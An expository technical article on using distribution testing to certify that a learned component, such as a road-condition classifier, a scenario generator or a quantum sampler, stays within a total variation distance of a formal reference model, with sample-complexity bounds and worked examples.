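# Testing whether a learned component matches a formal reference model within a distance bound

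## What it means to certify that a learned component matches a reference

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Such a proof needs an exact description of every part. A part trained on data, such as a neural network that interprets camera images, seldom has a description that anyone can reason about. One way around this is to write a short formal description of how the learned part should behave, then prove that the system meets its specification with that description in the part's place. The proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the learned part behaves like the description. Certifying the part means showing from samples, with a stated chance of error, that it stays within a stated distance of the description.

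The methods come from statistics and from distribution testing, a field of computer science that studies how few samples are needed to decide whether an unknown probability distribution has some property. Distribution testing is an offshoot of property testing, which grew out of work on checking programs (Canonne, 2020, *A Survey on Distribution Testing*).

### A road sensor with three outputs

Suppose a car's speed controller relies on a network that uses camera images to label the road ahead as icy, wet or dry. Changes in glare and camera noise can change the label even when the road stays the same. To verify the controller, engineers replaced the network with a table that lists the probability of each label in each driving condition. For thin ice at dusk, the table lists 0.70 for icy, 0.20 for wet and 0.10 for dry. The network's actual probabilities are 0.64, 0.21 and 0.15.

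The table and the network are both stochastic maps, meaning that each assigns to every input a probability distribution over outputs. Stochastic maps are also called Markov kernels, channels or conditional distributions, terms that *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (2019) lists as more or less synonymous. When inputs and outputs are continuous, the probability of any event must also be a measurable function of the input, as *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories* (2024) explains. A finite table meets that condition automatically. A component with no randomness is also a stochastic map, since it assigns probability 1 to a single output for each input. The table in the example is the reference model, the trusted formal description against which the tester compares the learned component.

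Total variation distance (TV) is the most common measure of the gap between two distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability at each output. Here the differences are 0.06, 0.01 and 0.05, which sum to 0.12, so the TV is 0.06. The sum is halved because any decrease in probability at one output must be matched by an increase elsewhere, so the sum counts each shift twice. TV ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outputs.

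An equivalent definition of TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, where an event is any set of labels. The event "the label is not icy" has probability 0.30 under the table and 0.36 under the network, a gap of 0.06, and no other event has a larger gap.

This second definition makes TV useful for safety claims. Suppose the engineers proved that, on thin ice at dusk, a car using the reference table brakes too late with probability at most 0.02. If the network is within ε of the table in TV, a car using the network brakes too late with probability at most 0.02 + ε. With the TV of 0.06 computed above, that bound is 0.08. The bound holds even though braking too late also depends on the rest of the car, because passing two distributions through the same process, even a random one, never increases the TV between them. The tester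 also doesn't need to know in advance which labels are dangerous.

The guarantee is additive, which makes it weak for rare events. If the reference is proved to have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a component within 0.01 of it could still fail about once in 100 uses. The guarantee also covers only a single use, and a distance of ε per use can grow to as much as Tε over T independent uses. For continuous outputs, testers often use other distances, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, that are easier to estimate from samples.

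### Three kinds of test

A hypothesis test checks whether the data give reason to reject a claim, called the null hypothesis. The level of the test is the permitted chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. The power is the chance of rejecting it when it is false, which is higher for a gross fault than for a slight one. The sample complexity is the number of samples N that the test needs to meet its error guarantees in the worst case.

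An identity test checks for evidence against the null hypothesis that the component equals the reference exactly. In Canonne's version, the tester picks a distance ε, and the test must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the two are equal and reject with probability at least 2/3 if their TV distance exceeds ε. If they differ by no more than ε, either answer counts as correct. The figure 2/3 is arbitrary because repeating the test and taking the majority answer can reduce the error probability to any δ, which multiplies the number of samples by about log(1/δ).

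Exact equality is a poor standard for anything learned from data. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in particle physics, where the error is in the reference. Physicists test collider data against the predictions of the Standard Model, but those predictions come from slightly inaccurate simulators, so a rejection may reflect an error in the simulator rather than new physics. The remedy is a tolerant test, which must accept anything within a small distance ε₁ of the reference and reject anything beyond a larger distance ε₂. Tolerance can require many more samples, an increase that *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) quantifies.

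The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the component is at least a given margin away from the reference, so anyone who claims that the two match must provide evidence that the distance is smaller. Drug regulators have long used such tests to decide whether a generic drug acts like the original.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Alternative | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | TV = 0 | TV > ε | The component differs from the reference |
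| Tolerant | TV ≤ ε₁ | TV ≥ ε₂ | The component is more than ε₁ away |
| Equivalence | TV ≥ ε₂ | TV ≤ ε₁ | The component is less than ε₂ away |

The tolerant and equivalence rows describe mirror-image problems that are about equally hard mathematically. Kania and colleagues prove that, for a known reference, the smallest workable gap between ε₁ and ε₂ is the same for both problems up to constant factors. Their proof reverses the answer of a tolerant test, which swaps its two error rates. A tester can use the same distance estimate for either purpose by changing the threshold. The tester raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds ε₁ by more than its likely error, and certifies the component when the estimate is below ε₂ by more than that error.

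The choice still matters to anyone who relies on the result, because testers conventionally fix the level in advance, often at 5 per cent, and accept whatever power the sample size allows. A tolerant test with a level of 5 per cent and a power of 50 per cent seldom rejects a good component, but it passes a bad one half the time.

### Why passing a test of equality is not a certificate

Suppose a tester runs the road sensor ten times on thin ice at dusk and counts the "dry" labels, which the reference table produces with probability 0.10. At a 5 per cent level, the tester can reject equality only if the count is four or more, because the reference yields three or more about 7 per cent of the time. A badly faulty network that labels the ice dry with probability 0.30, three times the reference rate, reaches a count of four or more with probability 0.35. It therefore passes about two tests out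 of three, and a report of "no significant difference from the reference" would be accurate but worthless. With 100 samples, the threshold becomes 16 and the test's power to detect the same fault rises above 99.9 per cent.

In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call reading a non-significant result as evidence of no difference one of the most widespread misreadings of statistics in the scientific literature. They point out that such a result can arise either because there is no difference that matters or because the sample was too small or too noisy to show one. In certification, this also creates a perverse incentive, because a developer who wants a component to pass a test of equality does best to collect little data.

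Passing a test is good evidence that a component is close to the reference if someone has proved the test's power. An identity test in Canonne's sense, run with as many samples as its sample complexity requires, accepts a component farther than ε from the reference with probability at most 1/3, or at most δ after enough repetition. This is effectively an equivalence test, and its value as a certificate comes entirely from its power. However, it is not guaranteed to accept a component that is very close to the reference but not identical to it.

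That weakness is clearest in large samples. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) observes that a test of exact equality will in practice reject every model once the data set is big enough, because no model is exactly right. The table below shows three imaginary test campaigns on a retrained version of the road sensor. The count is again of "dry" labels on thin ice at dusk, with a margin of 0.05 either side of the reference value of 0.10.

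| Samples | "Dry" labels | 90% confidence interval | Test of equality | Equivalence test | Smallest margin supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0.022 to 0.178 | Passes | Not certified | 0.078 |
| 400 | 42 | 0.080 to 0.130 | Passes | Certified | 0.030 |
| 40,000 | 4,200 | 0.102 to 0.108 | Fails | Certified | 0.008 |

The equivalence column uses the two one-sided tests procedure, the simplest kind of equivalence test. The tester certifies the component only after rejecting both the claim that the true rate is 0.15 or more and the claim that it is 0.05 or less. At the 5 per cent level, this means checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. (The intervals here use a normal approximation, which is rough at 40 samples.) In the smallest campaign, the observed rate matched the reference rate exactly, but the component was not certified because the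 interval extended well above 0.15. The largest campaign detected a real difference from the reference rate, but the difference was within the margin.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends choosing the margin before seeing the data. In psychology or medicine, this requires judgement about which effects matter. For a verified system, the margin can often be calculated from the specification and the proof. If the specification allows late braking with probability 0.07 and the proof gives 0.02 for the reference, the sensor may differ from the reference by a TV of at most 0.05. The original network has a TV of 0.06, so the argument does not cover it.

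Another option, shown in the last column of the table, is to report the tightest margin the data support and let readers compare it with their own. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this for a score on which 0.5 means chance. With more than eleven thousand paired trials, even a trivial departure from 0.5 would have been statistically significant. The study instead reports the smallest δ at which both one-sided tests reject, which is the observed departure from chance plus a multiple of its standard error.

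These figures concern one event, the label "dry". A certificate in TV must cover every event at once, and the number of samples it needs depends on the number of possible outputs, k.

### What the tester has to work with

How many samples a test needs depends on what the tester can see of the reference and the component. If the reference is an explicit table or formula, as with the road sensor, the tester compares samples from the component with it. This is called an identity test, a one-sample test or a goodness-of-fit test. Sometimes the formula gives probabilities only up to an unknown constant factor, which is common for models that assign each outcome a score. If the reference is a simulator that only produces samples, the tester needs a two-sample test, which compares two distributions using only samples from each. Computer scientists call this closeness testing. *The Price of Tolerance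 in Distribution Testing* calls it "equivalence testing", but it is unrelated to the equivalence tests of the drug regulators.

The weakest form of access to the component is a stream of samples, here a log of driving conditions and labels in whatever order they occurred on the road. Query access is better because the tester can choose a condition, set it up on a test track and sample the sensor there as often as needed. The strongest form is access to the probabilities themselves, which lets the tester read the number 0.64 directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of labels. Many networks compute such numbers internally, though a supplier may not expose them. For the road sensor, the tester would need the probability of each label over all the images that a condition can produce, which a network's score for a single image does not provide.

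### Average and worst inputs

So far we have considered one driving condition, but a component has to handle many. Suppose the table covers m = 100 conditions and the network matches it perfectly on 99. In the remaining condition, clear ice under a street lamp, the table assigns probability 1 to "icy" and the network always outputs "dry", so the TV there is 1.

If all conditions are equally common, the average TV is 0.01, but the worst-case TV, the largest over all inputs, is 1. The two figures support different claims. Canonne describes the average version for collections of distributions, weighting each input by how often it occurs, and shows that the averaged distance equals the distance between the two joint distributions of inputs and outputs. So an average TV of 0.01 means that, for a condition drawn at random with those weights, the network and the table give any event involving the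 condition and the label together probabilities that differ by at most 0.01. For example, the event "the car meets clear ice under a lamp and the label is dry" has probability 0.01 under the network and 0 under the table.

The average-case guarantee applies only while the weights stay the same. In a town where street lamps and clear ice make up a fifth of winter driving, the average TV of the same network is 0.2. The system itself can also shift the weights, for example if a route planner learns to prefer lit roads. Worst-case closeness does not depend on the weights, so it still holds if the listed conditions become more or less common.

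It is also harder to establish. A tester who sees conditions only at random, all equally likely, misses the faulty one in N samples with probability 0.99 to the power N, and needs 299 samples for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it. With query access, 100 samples are enough, one per condition, because a single "dry" where the table rules it out exposes the fault. One sample would not reveal a milder fault, such as a shift from 0.10 to 0.15, so the tester would have to run a full test at each of the 100 conditions.

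## A known table of outcomes: the cost of detecting a mismatch and of certifying closeness

In the simplest case, there is only one input, so the component is a single unknown distribution over k outcomes, and the reference is a table that lists a probability for each. A tester can estimate every probability directly when there are three road labels, but this is impractical when k is large. Suppose a learned generator produces scenarios for testing the car in simulation. There are a million possible combinations of weather, road layout and traffic, and the verification argument relies on all of them being equally likely. A tester who draws 100,000 scenarios will miss at least nine-tenths of the combinations, but that many draws are enough to detect a generator whose TV distance from the table is 0.1. Showing that a slightly imperfect generator is close enough takes many more draws.

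### Counting repeats

When the table is uniform, the tester only has to count repeats. Two samples from a distribution p over k outcomes match with probability Σpᵢ². This equals 1/k + Σ(pᵢ − 1/k)², so matches are least likely when p is uniform. If p is at total variation distance ε from uniform, the absolute deviations from 1/k sum to 2ε. The sum of their squares is smallest, at 4ε²/k, when every deviation has size 2ε/k. Any component at distance ε therefore has a match probability of at least (1 + 4ε²)/k.

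For ε = 0.1 this is an increase of only 4 per cent, but the number of pairs grows with the square of N. Among 100,000 samples there are five billion pairs, so the reference yields about 5,000 matches, with a standard deviation of 71. A generator at TV 0.1 yields at least 5,200 on average. If the tester rejects above 5,100 matches, it rejects a perfect generator about 8 per cent of the time, and it accepts a generator that spreads a TV of 0.1 evenly over all the scenarios about as often.

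In general, the excess is about 2ε²N²/k matches and the standard deviation is about N/√(2k), so the excess becomes detectable once N is on the order of √k/ε². Goldreich and Ron, whose work on graphs introduced the method to computer science, had a bound of √k/ε⁴. Canonne describes how Paninski and later authors removed the extra factor of 1/ε².

### From a uniform table to any table

If the table gives outcomes unequal probabilities qᵢ, some outcomes ought to repeat more than others, and the tester has to allow for this. Pearson's chi-squared statistic compares each count Xᵢ with its expected value Nqᵢ:

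Σ (Xᵢ − Nqᵢ)² / (Nqᵢ)

The statistic behaves badly when most expected counts are far below 1. An outcome with an expected count of 0.1 adds 8.1 to the sum if it appears once, although single appearances are unremarkable when there are many such outcomes. Modern tests subtract the count itself:

Z = Σ [(Xᵢ − Nqᵢ)² − Xᵢ] / (Nqᵢ)

With this change, one appearance of that outcome adds −1.9 and two appearances add 16.1, so the evidence again comes from repeats. For a uniform table, Z is the number of matches, rescaled and shifted.

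Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, analyse a test of this kind. They draw the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, a standard device that makes the k counts independent and increases the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor. Each count's variance then equals its mean, Npᵢ, so (Xᵢ − Nqᵢ)² averages Npᵢ + N²(pᵢ − qᵢ)². Subtracting Xᵢ cancels the first term, which leaves Z with a mean of N times Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ, a sum known as the chi-squared divergence, or χ².

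If the component matches the table, Z has mean 0 and standard deviation √(2k). If the total variation distance is at least ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives χ² ≥ 4ε², so the mean of Z is at least 4ε²N. Comparing 4ε²N with √(2k) again gives a sample size of order √k/ε².

If an outcome has almost no probability in the table, dividing by its tiny qᵢ could make it dominate the sum. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore set aside every outcome with a probability below ε²/(100k). They use about 1/ε² samples to check that the component does not produce these outcomes too often, then compute Z on the rest.

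The uniform table is the hardest case, as Canonne and Wimmer (2021) point out in *Identity testing under label mismatch*, and many other tables need fewer samples. Goldreich showed how to convert a uniformity test into a test for any table with only a constant-factor increase in samples, a result that *Improving Pearson's chi-squared test* (2023) cites. This is plausible because the tester can split outcomes. If the table gives an outcome probability 3/k, the tester can divide it into three sub-outcomes and assign each appearance to one of them at random. Splitting brings the table closer to uniform without changing the TV distance between component and table. Canonne (2022), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, gives self-contained proofs of the main results on testing against a known table.

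### Why no test can manage with fewer

Suppose a generator never produces half of the scenarios, chosen at random, and produces the others twice as often as it should. This is a gross fault, with a TV of 0.5 from the table. A tester who draws 100 samples has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a repeat. Otherwise the tester sees 100 different scenarios, which is also what the reference would almost always produce. The tester does not know which half is missing, so cannot detect the fault from which scenarios appear either. Repeats become common only at around √k samples, here 1,000, as in the birthday problem.

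Paninski brings ε into the lower bound with a subtler fault. He pairs the outcomes and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which member gets probability (1 + 2ε)/k and which gets (1 − 2ε)/k. The TV is exactly ε however the coins fall. A single sample from a pair reveals nothing, because either member was equally likely to get the higher probability. Two samples from the same pair reveal a little, because they are the same outcome with probability ½ + 2ε² instead of ½.

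Among N samples, two fall in the same pair of scenarios about N²/k times. Each time is like one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + 2ε², and telling such a coin from a fair one takes about 1/ε⁴ tosses. Setting N²/k equal to 1/ε⁴ gives N = √k/ε², which matches the number of samples the test uses. The full proof bounds the distance between the distributions of the entire sample set in the two cases, and shows that it stays near zero while N is well below √k/ε². This limit would not apply to a tester who could restrict the generator to a chosen pair of scenarios, but ordinary sampling does not allow that.

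### Learning the table, or sampling the reference

Learning the component's entire distribution and comparing it with the table takes order k/ε² samples. The observed frequency of an outcome is typically off by about √(pᵢ/N), and over k outcomes these errors can add up to √(k/N), which drops below ε once N exceeds k/ε². With 100,000 samples from a nearly uniform generator of a million scenarios, the observed frequencies are a TV distance of about 0.9 or more from the true probabilities, since at least nine-tenths of the scenarios never appear in the sample. The repeat test succeeds on the same data because it estimates one number instead of a million probabilities.

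Learning takes fewer samples when a component rarely produces outcomes outside a small set. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing*, prove that if s outcomes carry almost all the probability, on the order of s samples are enough to learn the distribution approximately. The tester does not need to know s, or which outcomes they are, in advance.

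A two-sample test, for a reference that is a simulator instead of a table, costs order √k/ε² or k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), whichever is larger. The statistic has the same form as before, with counts Yᵢ from the reference in place of the expected counts:

Σ [(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ] / (Xᵢ + Yᵢ)

The tester needs extra samples because it no longer has a record of which outcomes ought to repeat. In the construction that proves the lower bound, the two distributions agree on about k^(2/3) fairly common outcomes and disagree on a much larger number of rare ones. Nearly all the repeats come from the common outcomes, which makes the few that would reveal the disagreement hard to pick out.

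A simulator often takes fewer resources to run than the component, so a tester may be able to draw many more samples from the reference. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* that once the tester has drawn on the order of k samples from the reference, the number needed from the component falls to the identity-test rate, as if the tester had the table.

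They also show that repeating a test and taking the majority answer uses more samples than necessary to make errors rare. Repetition multiplies the number of samples by log(1/δ), while in the best tests the terms that grow with k increase only with the square root or cube root of log(1/δ). For an error probability of one in a million, the square root is about 4, compared with 14 for log(1/δ) itself.

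### The price of tolerance

So far the test only has to accept a component that matches the table exactly. Suppose a generator matches the table except that it produces one scenario an extra 0.1 per cent of the time. Its TV from the table is 0.001. Two samples are both that scenario with probability about one in a million, which doubles the match probability. In 100,000 samples this generator yields about 10,000 matches, so the repeat test rejects it far more decisively than the generator at TV 0.1, which yields 5,200.

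A tolerant test has to accept the first generator and reject the second. Gregory and Paul Valiant proved that if ε₁ and ε₂ are fixed constants, such as 0.05 and 0.1, any such tester needs order k/log k samples, only slightly fewer than the number of outcomes, k. The best general upper bound in Canonne's survey is order k/((ε₂ − ε₁)² log k), and it holds even if the reference is available only through samples.

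*The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* fills in the range between exact equality and constant tolerance. Its formal results use the l1 distance, which is the TV without the halving and so twice as large. With ε₁ and ε₂ in l1 and ρ = ε₁/ε₂², any tolerant identity test needs at least order

√k/ε₂² + (k/log k) · max(ρ, ρ²)

samples, and the paper's algorithm needs at most order

√k/ε₂² + k · max(ρ, ρ²).

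The first term in each line comes from detecting a mismatch, and the second comes from tolerating a small one. The two bounds differ by a factor of log k. The algorithm's proof also requires ε₁ to be below some fixed fraction of ε₂.

The favourite scenario shows why the number of samples needed, N, depends on ε₁/ε₂² rather than ε₁/ε₂. A large deviation (ε₂) spread thinly over all k outcomes produces only about N²ε₂²/k extra repeats. A small deviation (ε₁) concentrated on a few outcomes can put up to about Nε₁ samples in the wrong place, where they are easy to see. The large deviation produces the larger signal only if N²ε₂²/k exceeds Nε₁, so N must exceed kε₁/ε₂², or kρ. This is the first entry in the maximum, and it applies while N is below k. With more than k samples, the test can hold the signal from a small deviation down to about N^(3/2)ε₁/√k, and the same comparison gives kρ².

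Even the limit of Nε₁ depends on changing the statistic. In 100,000 samples, the favourite scenario appears about 100 more times than it should, which adds about 10,000 to a sum of squares. The generator at TV 0.1 adds only about 400 in total, across a million scenarios. The algorithm therefore draws two sets of samples, uses the first to estimate the likely size of each outcome's term, and divides the term from the second set by that estimate. Dividing by about 100 reduces the favourite's contribution to about 100. The algorithm does not take ε₁ as an input, so the same test becomes more tolerant as N grows.

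Tolerating a distance of up to ε₁ adds fewer samples than detection already requires, as long as ε₁ is no more than about 1/√k or ε₂/k^(1/4), whichever is smaller. Earlier arguments guaranteed this only up to ε₂/√k. With a million outcomes and ε₂ = 0.2, the limit rises from 0.0002 to 0.001 in l1 distance. The generator that favours one scenario has an l1 distance of 0.002, so it is already near the limit.

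### Faults that look alike

The lower bound comes from pairs of components that differ in their distance from the table but produce almost the same pattern of repeats. For example, one generator makes half of the scenarios 20 per cent too likely and the other half 20 per cent too unlikely, so its TV from the table is 0.1. A second generator never produces 2 per cent of the scenarios, produces another 2 per cent twice as often as it should, and gets the rest right, so its TV is only 0.02. For both generators, the scenarios in each group are chosen at random.

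Both generators have a match probability of 1.04/k, so counting matching pairs cannot separate them. Counting matching triples does not help either, because in both generators the upward deviations mirror the downward ones. The generators first differ in how often four samples match. In 100,000 samples, the expected numbers of scenarios that appear once, twice, three times and four times each differ by less than one between the generators, so a tester with that many samples cannot accept one and reject the other.

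The first three moments of the outcome probabilities agree, meaning the averages of their first, second and third powers. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* extends this agreement to moments of order up to about log k. It draws each outcome's probability at random from one of two distributions, whose average deviations correspond to ε₁ and ε₂ but whose moments agree up to that order. Each further matching moment shrinks the difference between the counts they produce. After about log k of them, the difference for a single outcome is well below 1/k, too small to add up to useful evidence even over all k outcomes.

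The remaining problem is to find how far apart ε₁ and ε₂ can be while the moments still agree. TV distance depends on the average absolute deviation, and the absolute value function has a sharp corner at zero that low-degree polynomials cannot approximate closely. Moments determine only the averages of polynomials, so two distributions can share many moments and still have quite different average absolute deviations. The largest such difference gives the lower bound.

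A sum of squares has no corner at zero, and Canonne notes that tolerating deviations in l2 distance, the square root of that sum, raises the number of samples needed by at most a constant factor. Kania and colleagues find a related pattern in a simpler model, where the tester sees d numbers with Gaussian noise added to each and must decide whether the true values are all zero. A sum of squares and a sum of absolute values detect departures in l1 distance equally well, but the sum of absolute values tolerates deviations larger by a factor of about d^(1/4), or roughly 32 for a million numbers.

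### A million outcomes in figures

The table below applies these formulas to the scenario generator. The l1 thresholds are ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.2, equivalent to TV thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1. The table omits all constant factors and uses natural logarithms.

| Task | Order of cost | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Detect l1 of 0.2, table known | √k/ε₂² | 25,000 |
| Detect l1 of 0.2, reference only sampled | k^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3) | 85,000 |
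| Accept l1 up to 0.1 and reject from 0.2: lower bound | (k/log k) · ρ² | 450,000 |
| The same: upper bound | k · ρ² | 6,250,000 |
| Learn the distribution to l1 of 0.2 | k/ε₂² | 25,000,000 |

ρ is 0.1/0.04 = 2.5, so ρ² = 6.25 is the larger entry in the maximum. The figures are useful for comparison but not for planning a test. The repeat test above needed 100,000 samples, four times the first figure, to reduce both error rates to 8 per cent. Using TV thresholds in the same formulas would also raise the figures by up to a factor of four, which the unknown constants absorb.

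Because ε₁ is half of ε₂, tolerant testing is about as hard as estimating the distance itself. Existing estimators do this with order k/(ε₂² log k) samples, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The required number of samples therefore scales like the smaller of the two figures in the range given for the tolerant test. The estimators that achieve this use about log k moments of the data, whereas the new algorithm uses only two.

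Kania and colleagues invert the result to find the smallest gap between ε₁ and ε₂ that a given number of samples can resolve. With 100 million samples, a million outcomes and distances in TV, the smallest gap is about 0.003 when ε₁ is at most 0.0001, ignoring constants and logarithms. It grows to 0.01 at ε₁ = 0.001 and to 0.03 at ε₁ = 0.01. At ε₁ = 0.1 the gap is 0.1, and the tester might as well estimate the distance directly.

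Chakraborty and colleagues prove that for any property that does not depend on how the outcomes are labelled, tolerance at most squares the number of samples needed, up to logarithmic factors. Testing against a uniform table comes close to this limit, because tolerance raises the number of samples from √k to almost k.

The rule can fail for other tables if the tester has additional information. Canonne and Wimmer study a component that is guaranteed to have the right list of probabilities but may have attached them to the wrong outcomes. Detecting a mismatch then takes only order log²k samples, a few hundred for a million outcomes with constants dropped. The guarantee hardly helps a tolerant test, which must accept small mix-ups and still needs almost k samples.

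### Other measures of closeness

The number of samples a tolerant test needs depends on how it defines "close". Daskalakis and colleagues consider tests that must reject any component with a TV of at least ε but use a different distance to decide which components must pass. If the test must accept every component with χ² of at most ε²/4, the number of samples stays at order √k/ε². If it must accept every component with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) of at most a small constant, the number rises to order k/log k. KL is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), and for small deviations its leading term is proportional to χ².

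The generators from the earlier examples show how differently the three distances can rank the same faults.

| Generator | TV | KL | χ² | Matches in 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Half of scenarios 20% too likely, half 20% too unlikely | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 5,200 |
| 2% of scenarios missing, 2% doubled | 0.02 | 0.028 | 0.04 | 5,200 |
| One favourite, an extra 0.1% of the time | 0.001 | 0.006 | 1.0 | 10,000 |

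The generator with one favourite is the closest of the three imperfect generators in TV and KL, but the farthest by a wide margin in χ². The repeat test in effect estimates χ², so a tester who defines closeness by χ² never has to accept a component that the test would reject. A KL-tolerant test lacks this advantage because it still has to handle the hard cases that the Valiants built to be close to the uniform table in TV, which are also close to it in KL.

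For certification, χ² tolerance is often a good choice because it takes fewer samples than TV tolerance. The test still rejects any component at a TV of ε or more, so a pass means the same as before. Using χ² affects only which good components can be relied on to pass. A generator whose probabilities are all within 5 per cent of the table's values has a χ² of at most 0.0025, which equals the tolerance of ε²/4 when ε = 0.1, so it qualifies. TV tolerance is needed only for a component whose errors are concentrated, such as one that generates a particular scenario too often.

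Testing with χ² tolerance takes fewer samples when the table is known, because χ² divides by the reference probabilities. In a two-sample test, the tester doesn't have those probabilities, so χ² tolerance also takes on the order of k/log k samples. Tolerance in l2 still requires no extra samples, but only up to a distance of about ε/√k, which is 0.0001 for a million outcomes and ε = 0.1.

KL also fails as a measure of what the test must reject. If the table rules out an outcome that the component produces once in a billion uses, the KL is infinite, yet the tester will probably need about a billion samples to see that outcome. The rate could be lower still, so no fixed number of samples works for every table. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, can be used instead. Unlike TV, it gives more weight to a rise from 0 to 0.01 than to a rise from 0.50 to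 0.51. Daskalakis and colleagues show that a test can reject at a Hellinger distance of ε with the usual √k/ε² samples.

### Covering fewer events

A proof may need much less than a certificate that covers every event. Suppose each scenario has a difficulty score, and the proof uses only the probability that the score exceeds some level. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all such thresholds at once. With N samples, the chance that any observed frequency is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²), whatever the value of k. About 740 samples are enough to estimate all these probabilities to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

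*When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (Shi, Wang and Ma, 2026) extends this idea to tolerant two-sample tests over other classes of events. It assumes that the events that best distinguish the two distributions belong to a chosen class. A test with useful guarantees then exists exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of outcomes that events in the class can divide in every possible way. The VC dimension is 2 for events of the form "above t" or "below t", and k for the class of all events on k outcomes.

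The test seldom rejects two distributions that are close, whatever those distributions are. But it reliably rejects two that are far apart only if the assumption about the class is correct, and a certificate of closeness depends on that second guarantee.

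## A quantum sampler: a reference too spread out to test

The scenario generator had a million possible outputs, and 100,000 samples were enough to detect a faulty generator. A quantum processor with 70 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, produces strings of 70 zeros and ones, so k, the number of possible outputs, is 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹. The reference model is quantum theory's formula for the probability of each string, given the circuit the processor runs.

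Physicists run such devices to show that a quantum computer can do something no classical computer could do in a reasonable time. In 2019 a 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to produce samples that the best estimate then available said would take a classical computer 10,000 years. Classical algorithms have since produced better samples in less time, as Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) recount in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*. Such claims depend on the device's distribution being close to the reference, because the proofs that sampling is hard for classical computers cover only distributions within a small distance of it, and one farther away might be easy to sample.

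*Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"* (Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues, 2018) examines how many samples are needed to establish that closeness. It considers an ordinary identity test in which the tester knows every reference probability to any precision and has unlimited computing power, but knows nothing about how the device works. The paper proves that the number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of qubits, n.

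### A bound for each reference

The worst-case figure of √k/ε² does not settle the matter, because many tables need fewer samples. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, found a bound that depends on the reference itself. It uses the 2/3-quasinorm of a list of numbers x:

‖x‖₂⸝₃ = (Σ xᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2)

It is a quasinorm rather than a norm because it violates the triangle inequality. For a uniform table, each of the k terms is k^(−2/3), so the sum is k^(1/3) and the quasinorm is √k, the largest possible for k outcomes. A table with infinitely many outcomes, each half as likely as the one before (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), has a quasinorm of only 2.2, about the same as for five equally likely outcomes.

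Before computing the quasinorm, Valiant and Valiant truncate the table. They delete the largest probability, then delete the smallest ones in turn for as long as the small ones deleted add up to no more than a limit t. If Q(t) is the quasinorm of what remains, the number of samples needed lies between

c₂ · max(1/ε, Q(2ε)/ε²) and c₁ · max(1/ε, Q(ε/16)/ε²),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that do not depend on the reference. In this section ε is an l1 distance, twice the TV.

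The deleted outcomes are ones where faults are easy to find. An error at the most likely outcome always comes with errors elsewhere that add up to the same size, and the tester can look for those. The tester counts the rarest outcomes together and needs about 1/ε samples to detect a component that produces them far too often.

The exponent 2/3 comes from the fault that is hardest to detect. Suppose the component raises or lowers each reference probability qᵢ at random by an amount dᵢ. In the repeat-counting statistic, the term (Xᵢ − Nqᵢ)² − Xᵢ then has a mean of N²dᵢ² and a standard deviation of about √2·Nqᵢ. Outcome i therefore contributes about N²dᵢ⁴/(2qᵢ²) to the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the best weighted sum. If the dᵢ must add up to ε, the total is smallest when dᵢ is proportional to qᵢ^(2/3). Valiant and Valiant give the same worst case in *Instance Optimal Distribution Testing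 and Learning*. In that case the total is N²ε⁴/(2‖q‖²), where ‖q‖ is the quasinorm of the table, and it becomes large enough to detect the fault once N is on the order of ‖q‖/ε².

The same calculation gives the best weights. The optimal test divides each term by qᵢ^(2/3), where the chi-squared test divides by qᵢ.

### The largest probability

Hangleiter and colleagues derive a simpler lower bound that requires only the largest reference probability, q₀. Every entry x left in the truncated table is at most q₀, so

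x^(2/3) = x · x^(−1/3) ≥ x · q₀^(−1/3).

The remaining entries add up to at least 1 − 2ε − q₀. Summing the inequality over them and raising both sides to the power 3/2 gives

Q(2ε) ≥ (1 − 2ε − q₀)^(3/2) / √q₀.

For a fixed small ε, a test therefore needs at least on the order of 1/√q₀ samples. If no string has a probability above one in a trillion, this is at least about a million samples, and dividing by ε² raises the number further.

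To see why, suppose a device cheats by storing L strings recorded from a perfect sampler and printing one of them at random each time. The stored strings have a total reference probability of at most Lq₀, so if L is 1/(2q₀), the TV distance between the device and the reference is at least 1/2. But a tester who does not know the list cannot tell these strings from fresh samples until one repeats, which takes about √L samples. A learned generator that only reproduces its training data is such a device.

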